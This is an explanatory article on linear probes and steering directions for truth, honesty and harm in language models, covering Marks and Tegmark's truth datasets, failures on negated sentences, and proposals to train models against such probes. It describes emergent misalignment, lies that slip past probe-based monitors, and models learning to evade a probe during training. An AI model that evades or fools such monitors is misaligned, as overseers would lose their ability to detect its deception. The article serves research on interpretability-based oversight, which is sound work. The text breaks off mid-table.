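# Truth and harm directions inside language models as targets for training

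## Why training might aim at a concept the model already has

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, computing many intermediate numbers as it does. Researchers have found that simple arithmetic on those numbers can often separate true statements from false ones, honest answers from deceptive ones, and harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer can use such a readout to monitor the model while it runs, or to train it, for instance by rewarding answers that the readout classifies as honest. Whether such training makes sense depends on whether the readout tracks truth and harm themselves or something that happened to go along with them in the examples used to develop it.

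Training usually works on outputs alone. Developers show a model good answers, or collect ratings of its answers and make well-rated ones more likely. This determines what the model writes on those examples but leaves open how it gets there. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* quotes a passage in which Olah, who studies the insides of neural networks, and several coauthors hoped that feedback on a network's decision process might teach it to decide "for the right reasons". They also warned that people could end up training a model merely to look the way they want.

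### Picking out a learned concept

Anyone who wants to attach a reward to a concept has to find the concept first, and a debate about evolution shows why that is hard. People fear death, but the genome can't wire in that fear directly, with a circuit that detects the thought of death and sets off an alarm. The genome fixes its wiring plan before the brain has learned anything, while the concept of death forms later, through learning, in neurons that nobody could identify in advance. The circuit would therefore have nothing to connect to. A built-in circuit could, however, respond to face-like patterns of light, because the genome determines where the cells in the retina sit.

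People blind from birth lend the argument some support. They care about others as much as anyone does, but their brains assign functions to different regions, so a circuit wired to check the usual location of the concept "person" would check the wrong place. An engineer who wants a network to value trees has the same problem, because nobody can write code before training that will read off how many trees the trained network represents.

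Critics of the argument reply that there is no need to know in advance where a concept will form in the brain. A few pictures of trees could be stored until the brain has finished learning, then run through it to find the neuron that responds most strongly. The examples would pick out the concept wherever it had formed, without defining its boundary. Defenders doubt that this works for abstract ideas, since children often have to hear from an adult that a dead person is not asleep. Leaving the boundary undefined can also let the wrong thing qualify. A newly hatched chick follows the large moving thing that stays near it, which is almost always a parent, but it will follow a human or a glider that takes the parent's place.

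Picking out a concept by examples is practical for artificial networks because researchers can read every number in a trained network. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, count this access as the great advantage of studying a language model over studying a person. The usual ways of finding out what a person believes, such as offering bets, do not work on a model, because it cannot receive a payout.

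### From examples to a direction

Given the prompt "New Orleans is in", an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of computations called layers. Each layer moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, processes every token's list, and adds the results to a running sum called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into probabilities for the next token, which are high for "Louisiana" and low for "banana". Each list is called an activation, such as the several thousand numbers at the word "in" after the fifteenth layer.

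A model acquires this ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A base model has had only pretraining, and may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with another quiz question. A chat model is trained further to act as an assistant, often on human ratings of its answers, and replies "Paris".

An activation of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Suppose a researcher runs 500 true and 500 false statements through a model and records the activation at the end of each. Subtracting the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones gives the difference-in-means direction:

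θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

For a new statement with activation h, the product θ·h measures how far h lies along the direction, and the researcher interprets a larger value as "more true". A linear probe is a small classifier of similar form, z(h) = w·h + b, with w and b fitted to separate the labelled examples. If the probe works, z is above zero for "Paris is in France" and below zero for "Paris is in Japan". This is the method from the tree-picture example, applied to statements.

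Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1.0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly, and anything below 0.5 means it tends to rank them in the wrong order. A lie-detecting probe with an AUROC of 0.84 scores a random lie above a random honest answer 84% of the time.

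A high AUROC means that the activations contain the information. Researchers test whether the direction also affects what the model writes by steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model runs, or removing the part of each activation that lies along it. For example, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the difference in mean activations between a model's well-behaved and badly behaved answers as the direction. Adding it to a well-behaved model produced bad behaviour, and removing it from several badly behaved models improved their behaviour.

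### Aiming by feedback and aiming by readout

Training can aim at an internal concept in two ways. In aiming by feedback, a trainer rewards good answers, and the update strengthens whatever internal features helped produce them. The trainer does not identify a direction or inspect the model's internals. According to the evolutionary argument above, the genome is limited to this method because it can tie reward to sensory input, but the concepts must be learned. In aiming by readout, a trainer first fits a probe or direction and then uses its readings in training.

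The best evidence that feedback can act on an existing concept comes from emergent misalignment, an unintended effect in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Most of the effect disappeared when researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a small set of directions that exist before the fine-tuning begins and are associated with the kind of character the model is playing. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without this fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

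Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four openly available models, where the harmful fine-tuning amplified features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Machine-written question-and-answer pairs produced the effect, but human-written documents with the same content did not reliably do so. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the fine-tuning also degrades the model's ability to keep different characters apart. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* cites work in which the generalization was beneficial, with fine-tuning on one set of facts making a model more truthful about unrelated facts.

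Feedback may equally strengthen the wrong concept, and Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, set out why. Training commonly maximises a reward r while penalising departures from the original model π₀. For a prompt x and response y, the best possible result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Raters reward several things at once, so one can treat r as a sum of terms log cᵢ(x,y), each scoring how strongly the response shows one concept. If the concepts are statistically independent, the formula becomes

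π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ∏ cᵢ(x,y)^(1/β)

and every concept in the product becomes more common in the model's answers. Nothing in it distinguishes the concepts that raters meant to reward from those that merely went along with them. If true answers in the data also tend to sound confident, training pays for confidence as well as truth.

Training can target a concept more specifically by using a readout of it from the model's activations. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, lists the main methods. A trainer can add a probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so that the update follows the probe's gradient. The trainer can also use the score as part of a reward without passing gradients through the probe, or add and remove directions in the activations during training. With any of these methods, the trainer can refit the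 probe as the model changes. Probe scores can also decide which of two answers a dataset marks as preferred. Researchers have already used a lie detector to label training data, and have used probe readings as rewards to discourage false claims.

### The human concepts

Truth, belief and honesty can easily differ in everyday life. Suppose a train leaves at 9:25, whatever anyone believes. A clerk with an old timetable who tells a passenger that it leaves at 9:10 is being honest, but the statement is false. Another clerk wants the passenger to miss the train and tries to give a wrong time, but happens to say 9:25. This clerk is being dishonest even though the statement is true.

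Truth, belief and honesty are connected, because truth is the standard that beliefs have to meet. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes this point and adds that a mind can represent something without believing it, so finding a representation of a statement inside a model does not by itself show that the model believes it. Honesty tests therefore compare a model's answer with what it states elsewhere. One test prompt asks for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. A model counts as dishonest if it says under neutral questioning that the animal was real and then writes the article as though it were not, but not if it is only repeating a mistaken view of dinosaurs.

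Harmfulness is a property of a request or text, distinct from a model's act of refusing. Asking a locksmith to open a neighbour's door while the neighbour is on holiday is harmful even if the locksmith agrees, and a locksmith may refuse a harmless job simply because it is late. A model can likewise give less harmful answers while rarely refusing. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers took a chat model with its refusals removed and trained it against probes for harmfulness. When asked how to make a bomb, it treated "bomb" as a word for a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The selected models' answers to harmful requests became far less harmful, though at most 1% were explicit refusals.

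### Why a target needs more than a monitor

If a lie detector misses one lie in a hundred on test cases and is used only to monitor a fixed model, its operator can expect about the same miss rate in use, as long as the cases remain similar. Training the model on the detector's readings removes that assurance, because the model changes in response to them. Training penalises the ninety-nine lies that the detector flags but not the one it misses. If the missed lie is rewarded on other grounds, each update makes lies of that kind more frequent. Eventually most of the remaining lies may be undetectable, even without any change to the detector or any plan by the model to evade it. Optimisation favours cases where the detector's readout and the concept differ, however rare they were at the start.

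In the experiment with the fajitas, researchers fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers and trained two models to move their activations to the harmless side. When they held the probes fixed, the activations crossed to that side and the probe loss fell to zero, but scores for harmful answers stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they refitted the probes after every update, harmful answers became much rarer. The same procedure with dishonesty probes raised another model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several combined.

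How a probe's readings enter the training probably matters too. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that using the probe's score as a reward is safer than including it in the loss. If the score is in the loss, gradient descent can compute a small rotation of the activations that lowers the loss, and such a rotation is much easier to learn than a change in behaviour. With rewards, training selects among answers the model already gives. If an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 sampled answers for cheating, the model did not cheat in nearly all of the other 16, so reinforcing them mostly reinforces good conduct. But one participant in the discussion of Nanda's essay expected evasion learned through rewards to defeat many probes at once, whereas gradients through a single probe would mostly disable that probe.

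Nanda argues that gradient descent tends to learn whatever is easiest, so training on a readout can work even if the readout can be fooled, as long as good behaviour is easier to learn than evasion. This condition is much easier to meet than making the readout unbreakable, but whether a given direction meets it has to be tested experimentally.

### Five questions for any direction

The following questions apply to any direction that researchers propose as a reading of truth, honesty or harm.

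1. What labels did the researchers fit it to? A direction can be no more specific than its labels. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the data for a probe for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, came from system prompts that encouraged a sycophantic character. Such a probe may pick up the instruction as well as the flattery.

2. Which lookalikes did they rule out? A lookalike is a property that accompanies the intended concept in the data without being that concept. Truth has many, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is settled, and those tend also to be easy to check online and widely accepted. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested published truth probes on sentences containing "not", which the original data lacked. On common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

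3. Where does it transfer? A concept should show up outside the dataset that located it. For the coding task in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, a probe fitted to answers from the task itself reached an AUROC of 0.98, and a deception probe fitted to unrelated data reached 0.84 on the same test. The second figure is respectable for a monitor and leaves a good deal of room for optimisation to exploit.

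4. Does the model use it in producing answers? Information can sit in the activations without affecting the output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the direction makes the model pick the newspaper, the direction does some of the work that a belief does.

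5. Does it survive further training? Herrmann and Levinstein decline to require this of a belief, since most people use a model whose weights no longer change. A training target cannot do without it, because the training that relies on the direction also alters the model. The kind of training makes a difference: *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which works through rewards, largely preserved a model's internal features, while fine-tuning on example answers created many new ones and discarded others. Nanda worried that repeatedly refitting a probe during training would eventually leave nothing for any probe to find. The evidence so far is more encouraging. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh linear probes fitted after such training still reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98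 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the original models, though on test examples of the same kind as those used for fitting. The paper leaves open what stronger optimisation would do.

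## True and false statements in Llama 2

Many studies of truth inside language models reuse data and methods from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which were developed on Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. Earlier in 2023, Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Li and colleagues had made a model's answers more truthful by shifting its activations along a direction while it generated text, a technique they called inference-time intervention. After published probes had failed on sentences containing "not", Marks and Tegmark turned to simpler data, tests across unrelated subjects and interventions on the model itself. The final version of their paper, from 2024, covers models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training (7B, 13B and 70B). All three models are far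 behind current ones, and the work matters today mainly for its methods.

### Statements that nobody disputes

Marks and Tegmark defined truth narrowly, as the factuality of a declarative statement, and used only simple, unambiguous and uncontroversial statements. One dataset has 1,496 statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They used cities with more than 500,000 people and left out any that shared a name with another on the list. For the false statements, they drew a wrong country at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, because a probe might otherwise have learned that statements ending in "China" tend to be true.

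Another 354 statements concern Spanish vocabulary, such as the false statement "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'". Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted words that have several good translations. Two further datasets compare numbers written as words. One contains "x is larger than y" and the other "x is smaller than y" for every ordered pair of different numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine, excluding multiples of ten, which gives 45 × 44 = 1,980 statements in each. The two statements about each ordered pair have opposite truth values.

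The remaining datasets vary the sentence form or the topic. Some add "not" to the city and translation statements, and others join two city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" statements, each half is independently true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so the whole statement is true half the time. For harder tests, Marks and Tegmark took thousands of claims about companies and general knowledge from other researchers. These claims are messier. For example, "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" counts as true.

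### Finding where to look

The 13B model has 40 layers, so even a short sentence produces hundreds of activations to choose from. Marks and Tegmark narrowed the choice by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another.

The prompt contained two statements about cities, each followed by the label TRUE or FALSE, and then a third statement for the model to label: "The city of Chicago is in Canada." Changing "Chicago" to "Toronto" makes this statement true. The experiment had four steps.

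1. Run the model on the Toronto prompt and store the activation at every token and layer.
2. Run the model on the Chicago prompt, but replace the activation at one token and one layer with the stored one from the Toronto run.
3. Let the rest of the computation continue from the altered activation, and record how much more probable TRUE is than FALSE as the next word.
4. Repeat this for every other token and layer.

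If a replacement moves the answer towards TRUE, the answer depends on information in the activation at that place. Replacements had this effect in three places. At the city's name, the new activation passes the city's identity, Toronto, to later layers. It cannot encode whether the statement is true, because the model processes text from left to right and has not reached the country. At the end of the prompt, the activations already encode the answer, and converting them directly into next-token probabilities puts words like "true" at the top.

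The third place, group (b) in the paper, lay between these two, over the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, in layers 8 to 14. By then the model has processed the whole statement but not the prompt for a label. Marks and Tegmark inferred that these activations encode a summary of the statement, including its truth value. They fitted their probes for the 13B model at the full stop in layer 14. In the 70B model the same pattern appeared for city statements but not for translations, so the best location for a probe can depend on the subject even within one model.

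### Why the best classifier may give the wrong direction

The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression, which adjusts the probe's weights until it separates the labelled examples as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark argued that this can tilt the probe away from the direction along which the model represents truth. A small example shows how. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, that truth moves them along (1, 0), and that an unrelated property, say how formal the sentence is, moves them along (1, 1). An activation is then

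x = t·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1)

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f varies from sentence to sentence whatever the truth value.

The difference-in-means direction θ is (2, 0). It points exactly along truth because formality averages out. It is an imperfect classifier, because its reading is proportional to t + f, and a very formal falsehood can score higher than an informal truth. Logistic regression will find a direction close to (1, −1), which makes no mistakes because its reading is exactly t. But (1, −1) equals 2·(1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to the activations to make a statement "more true" also makes the statement less formal.

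A correction turns the difference in means into a better classifier for data of the same kind:

p(x) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's mean from its members, so it describes the variation among true statements and among false ones. The function σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ tilts the boundary to account for properties like formality. Marks and Tegmark proved that logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ if both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. They used this correction only to classify new statements from the same dataset.

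Later measurements fit this account. *How Context Shapes Truth* (January 2026) compared four kinds of probe in newer models, testing each on statements held out from the probe's training data. Logistic regression and another boundary-fitting method were the most accurate, and the difference in means did reasonably well.

The plain direction, the difference in means, can also be used to remove a concept. According to a theorem that Marks and Tegmark take from Belrose and colleagues, no linear probe can beat a constant guess once the two classes have the same mean. Removing a single direction makes the means equal only if that direction is the difference in means, so a trainer who wanted to delete linear information about truth from an activation by removing just one direction would have to remove this one.

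### From numbers to Spanish

Marks and Tegmark first plotted each dataset along the few axes on which its activations varied most. True and false statements usually formed separate clusters, but the direction from one cluster to the other sometimes differed between datasets. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in a common direction in the 70B model.

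Three explanations could account for why true and false statements separate clearly within each dataset, but along different directions in different datasets. The model may have no truth direction, only features such as the size of numbers or the association between a city and its country, each of which happens to match truth in one dataset. It may have several truth directions, one for each type of statement. Or it may have one truth direction along with other features that match truth in some datasets and oppose it in others. Marks and Tegmark favoured the last explanation, which is easiest to follow with the number statements.

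Let t be the model's direction for truth and a its direction for "the first number is the bigger one". In the "larger than" dataset, the true statements are exactly those in which the first number is bigger. In the "smaller than" dataset, they are exactly those in which it is not. The two differences in means are therefore

θ(larger) = t + a and θ(smaller) = t − a.

If t and a are at right angles, the cosine of the angle between these two directions is

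(|t|² − |a|²) / (|t|² + |a|²).

When a is much longer than t, the cosine is close to −1 and the datasets separate in opposite directions, as in the 13B model. When t is longer, the cosine is positive. On this reading, the larger model represents truth more prominently, relative to the comparison of the numbers, than the 13B model does. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models develop more general concepts as they grow, and that the surface features that dominate in small models work only on narrow data.

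The formulas also suggest fitting a probe to both number datasets together. The average of t + a and t − a is t, so the lookalike a should cancel, leaving the truth direction t. In the 13B and 70B models, probes fitted this way classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, even though two-digit numbers have nothing to do with Spanish vocabulary. This held for difference in means, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search, which uses no truth labels and looks for a direction along which statements and their opposites lie far apart.

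Probes also transferred better in larger models. The difference in means did worse than the other two methods in the 7B model and about as well in the larger ones. The transfer results count against the first explanation, since a property unrelated to truth would have to coincide with truth in both arithmetic and vocabulary. They are weaker evidence against the second, because probes transferred well between some types of statement and badly between others.

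### Truth and probable text

A probe trained on true and false statements might only detect wording that the model expects, because true statements can also be more probable. For example, "Paris is in France" is more likely to appear in writing than "Paris is in Japan". Marks and Tegmark measured this overlap using the probabilities that the 70B model assigned to whole statements. The correlation between truth and probability was r = .85 for city statements and .95 for translations, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

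Inserting "not" reverses the relation between truth and probability. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but its words often occur together, and the model assigns it a higher probability than many true negated statements. The correlation was −.63 for negated city statements and −.89 for negated translations. A probe that tracked probability would therefore do well on the plain statements and worse than guessing on the negated ones.

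To see how a probe for text probability behaves, Marks and Tegmark built one. They had an earlier Llama model write 10,000 passages of up to 100 tokens, ending each with either the most probable next token or the hundredth most probable. The passages resembled ordinary web text and had no truth labels. Probes fitted to distinguish the two kinds of ending did well at separating true from false statements in the plain translations, but did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. Probes fitted to statements about cities and their negations avoided this failure, correctly classifying 96% of negated translations in the 13B model and 99% in the 70B. Truth probes can therefore detect something that probability does not explain, at least when their training data include both plain and negated statements.

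### How much the wording gives away

A classifier may also label some of these statements correctly without using a language model. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested how well this works by training ordinary classifiers on only the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in each statement. A probe has to exceed their accuracy before its score is evidence about the model's activations.

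Within most of the datasets, the floor was near the 0.5 expected from guessing. It was 0.46 for city statements and 0.65 for translations, with a wide margin of error for translations (0.52 to 0.76). For number statements, it was 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than". A simple classifier can learn from examples that a "larger than" statement is likely to be true if "ninety" comes at the start and false if it comes at the end. A near-perfect probe score on held-out number statements is therefore no evidence that the model represents their truth.

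Transfer between datasets is a harder test for classifiers that rely on wording, because clues from one dataset seldom help with another. Garg trained the classifiers on one group of statements, tested them on another, and compared the results with the accuracies that Marks and Tegmark had published for their difference-in-means probes.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
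|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger than and smaller than | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Larger than | Smaller than | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows strongly support the original claim. Wording learned from numbers is useless for Spanish, and the probes come close to perfect. Garg expresses this as the share of the available room that a probe recovers:

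U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 0.49 and a ceiling of 1, the transfer from numbers to translations scores (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94. This score is approximate because a better text classifier might raise the floor.

In the bottom row, the wording classifier gets every statement wrong. It labels a statement true when the first number is bigger, which is the wrong answer once "larger" becomes "smaller". The 13B probe scores almost as low, at 0.07, so the direction it learned from "larger than" statements mostly tracks which number is bigger. The 70B probe does much better but is still close to guessing. This qualifies the finding that the 70B model separates both datasets along a common direction. The model may have a truth direction, but "larger than" statements alone do not isolate it. In the formulas above, a probe along t + a scores near 50% on "smaller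 than" statements when t and a are about equally long.

In the cities row, the wording classifier falls below chance because the negated dataset repeats every pair of city and country with the opposite label, so a classifier that has memorised the pairs gets them wrong. The 70B probe also falls below chance, although the smaller model's probe reached 0.75. Larger models gave better transfer on average, but not for every pair of datasets.

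The two successful probes were both fitted to data that paired statements with their opposites. Neither of the probes fitted to one-sided data transferred reliably to the opposite form. Anyone using such a direction in training would therefore have to know in advance which opposites to include, which is easy for "larger" and "smaller" but much harder for the properties that can be mistaken for truth in ordinary conversation.

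### Changing the model's answer

To test whether the model uses these directions, Marks and Tegmark steered the activations in group (b), which patching had identified. The prompt gave two labelled statements about Spanish words and then a third for the model to label. They scaled each direction so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. They added it when the third statement was false and subtracted it when the statement was true.

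They measured the effect through PD, the probability of the answer TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For false statements the score is

(PD of false statements after steering − PD of false statements before) / (PD of true statements − PD of false statements before)

A score of 0 means steering changed nothing, and a score of 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. If PD is normally 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and steering raises the PD of false statements to 0.45, the score is 0.85 / 1.0 = 0.85. The score for making true statements look false is calculated the same way in reverse. In the table, the number before each slash is for false statements steered towards TRUE, and the number after it is for true statements steered towards FALSE.

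| Data behind the direction | Difference in means, 13B | Logistic regression, 13B | Difference in means, 70B | Logistic regression, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | .77 / .90 | .13 / .19 | .58 / .89 | .55 / .99 |
| Cities and negated cities | .85 / .97 | .33 / .52 | .81 / .95 | .61 / 1.00 |
| Larger than | .71 / .79 | .28 / .27 | .67 / 1.01 | .61 / .96 |
| Larger than and smaller than | .26 / .53 | .07 / .13 | .66 / 1.03 | .54 / 1.02 |
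| Probable and improbable text | .70 / .54 | .05 / .08 | .68 / .27 | .18 / .46 |

In the 13B model, directions from logistic regression had far less effect than differences in means, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. This is expected from the argument about tilting, and it means that in practice a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its direction steers the model. In the 70B model, the gap in effect mostly disappears.

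Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) used *MURANO*, a software package for experiments of this kind, to repeat the strongest intervention on the 13B model. They obtained .88 and .98, close to the original .85 and .97. Probe accuracies were less stable, differing from the published figures by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons.

Two rows of the table fit the theory badly. Adding "smaller than" statements should remove the lookalike, and it did make the probes more accurate on translations. But in the 13B model it also cut the steering effect from .71 to .26, and Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this. In the last row, the direction came from probable and improbable endings of ordinary text, without truth labels, yet it moved false statements towards TRUE almost as well as the direction from city statements did (.70 against .77). In the 70B model it did better than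 the city direction (.68 against .58).

Marks and Tegmark point to the test data as a possible reason. Truth and probability correlate at .95 for the plain translations, so pushing a statement towards "probable" may have nearly the same effect as pushing it towards "true". Steering negated translations, where truth and probability are negatively correlated, would have distinguished the two effects better. The classification results therefore separate truth from probability much better than the interventions do. The interventions were also tested only on a label that the prompt had just taught the model to give, so they don't show whether the direction affects what the model asserts when it writes freely.

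### Newer models and further training

Directions fitted to the same simple statements work in current models. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) fitted them to plain text and then tested them on new statements in chat format. The AUROC was 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Changing the format shifted all the scores up or down without altering the direction, so a threshold set on plain text would need to be reset for chat.

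*Social Priors* (2026) offers a limited test of whether such a direction survives further training. The study fitted one direction to city and translation statements and their negations in Qwen3-32B, froze it, and applied it to fifteen versions of the model that had been taught different claims about the world through further training. On 200 new statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. The direction would be less useful in practice than those figures suggest, because at a threshold that held false positives to 1%, the median detection rate was only 50%. The further training also did not reward a high truth reading, which would have put pressure on the direction itself.

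### What simple statements cannot separate

Marks and Tegmark say that their data cannot separate truth from other properties that settled facts share, such as being widely believed. Adding negations does not help, since "Paris is not in Japan" is just as uncontroversial as "Paris is in France". A model rewarded for a high reading along the truth direction could therefore score well by repeating popular errors, which would make it less truthful on the questions where a true answer is unwelcome or unfamiliar.

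The model also needs to do little more than recall a fact or compare two numbers to judge these statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) extended the city data to questions that require counting and found truth directions much less reliable on those questions.

Marks and Tegmark's definition leaves out several things that matter in a truthful assistant, including correct answers to questions, insincere opinions such as "I like that plan", and falsehoods written on request. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model replies that Paris is in Egypt, the model is only following instructions and deceives nobody. A trainer has no reason to expect a direction fitted to statements about cities to treat that reply differently from a lie.

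## Sentences with "not" and sentences that need working out

If a direction tracks truth, "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" should fall on opposite sides of it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes for LLaMA 30b, an early Meta model. The training statements covered subjects such as animals, cities, companies and scientific facts, and hardly any contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann tested each probe on a subject missing from its training data, and then on negated statements about that subject. In a second round, they also trained the probes on affirmative statements about that subject and negated statements about a different one.

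| Tested on | Trained on | Accuracy at three late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative statements, other subjects | 0.81–0.83 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative statements, other subjects | 0.37–0.41 |
| Negated facts | Affirmative statements, all subjects, plus negated company statements | 0.53–0.60 |
| Companies | Affirmative statements, other subjects | 0.72–0.77 |
| Negated company statements | Affirmative statements, other subjects | 0.43–0.56 |
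| Negated company statements | Affirmative statements, all subjects, plus negated facts | 0.57–0.63 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 0.50. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. They compared this to an image classifier that learns to recognise grass instead of cows because it has only seen cows on grass and camels on sand.

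One listed lookalike for truth is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would label every negated statement false and score about 0.50 on them. The scores near 0.40 on negated facts instead require a property that tends to point the wrong way when a sentence contains "not".

Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search. It gives a statement and its negation the scores p⁺ and p⁻, and adjusts the probe to minimise

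(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the scores add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A probe can satisfy both conditions by detecting the word "not". At one layer the average score was 0.99 for sentences without a negation and 0.01 for sentences with one, whether or not they were true. Accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%, even after a correction that was supposed to hide the grammatical difference.

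### How a lookalike reverses the reading

Suppose activations have two coordinates. One is truth, and the other is how closely the city and country in a sentence are associated, regardless of the sentence's meaning. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

A researcher who has only affirmative statements finds the true ones at (1, 2) and the false ones at (−1, −2). The difference-in-means direction is

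(1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4)

and it classifies these statements perfectly. Adding negated statements to the training data changes the averages. The true statements now lie at (1, 2) and (1, −2), which average to (1, 0), and the false ones average to (−1, 0). The direction becomes (2, 0).

| Statement | Activation | Score along (2, 4) | Score along (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | +10 | +2 |
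| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | +2 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | +6 | −2 |

The direction (2, 4) classifies both negated statements wrongly, while (2, 0) classifies all four statements correctly. As with the number statements in Llama 2, the reading along (2, 4) reverses because its lookalike coordinate is the larger one. The researcher can't detect this from affirmative statements alone, because their two coordinates always agree.

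Real activations can behave similarly. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Its AUROC was 0.98 on new affirmative statements and 0.08 on negated ones. A direction fitted to both kinds reached 0.95 on the negated statements. The cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions was −0.42, compared with −0.6 between (2, 4) and (2, −4) in the example.

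### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that this structure is common to many models. In their account, true and false statements separate within a plane spanned by two directions. A general direction, t_G, points from false to true in every sentence. A polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. An activation is then roughly

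average for the topic + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Fitting a probe to affirmative statements gives t_G + t_P, and fitting one to negated statements gives t_G − t_P. In the worked example, t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2).

Bürger and colleagues found the plane in Llama models and Google's Gemma models, and built a classifier that learns the general direction from simple affirmative and negated statements. The classifier was correct on 94% of simple statements. On lies that a model told in 52 realistic scenarios, its accuracy was 93.8% according to the slides for their talk, but 82% according to the abstract on the conference website. In an online summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger reported accuracies on these lies of 79% for ordinary logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search.

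A reader of the summary asked whether t_G is a basic feature of the model or a sum of narrower features that might not occur together in French text, for example. Bürger could not rule out the second possibility. The direction had transferred to new topics, new sentence types and other final punctuation, but Bürger agreed that many more such tests were needed.

### From association to truth across the layers

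Bürger and colleagues analysed each model at a single layer. In 2026, Poulis and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of two Llama and two Gemma chat models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used nine tasks that require increasing amounts of work.

| Task | What the statement claims |
|---|---|
| F0 | A city is in a country |
| F1 | A city is not in a country |
| F2 | Two city facts are both true |
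| F3 | Exactly so many of two cities are in a country |
| F4 | Exactly so many of five cities are in a country |
| F5 | Two such counts over six cities are both right |
| A1 | The result of one arithmetic operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | The result of two operations |
| A3 | The result of three operations |

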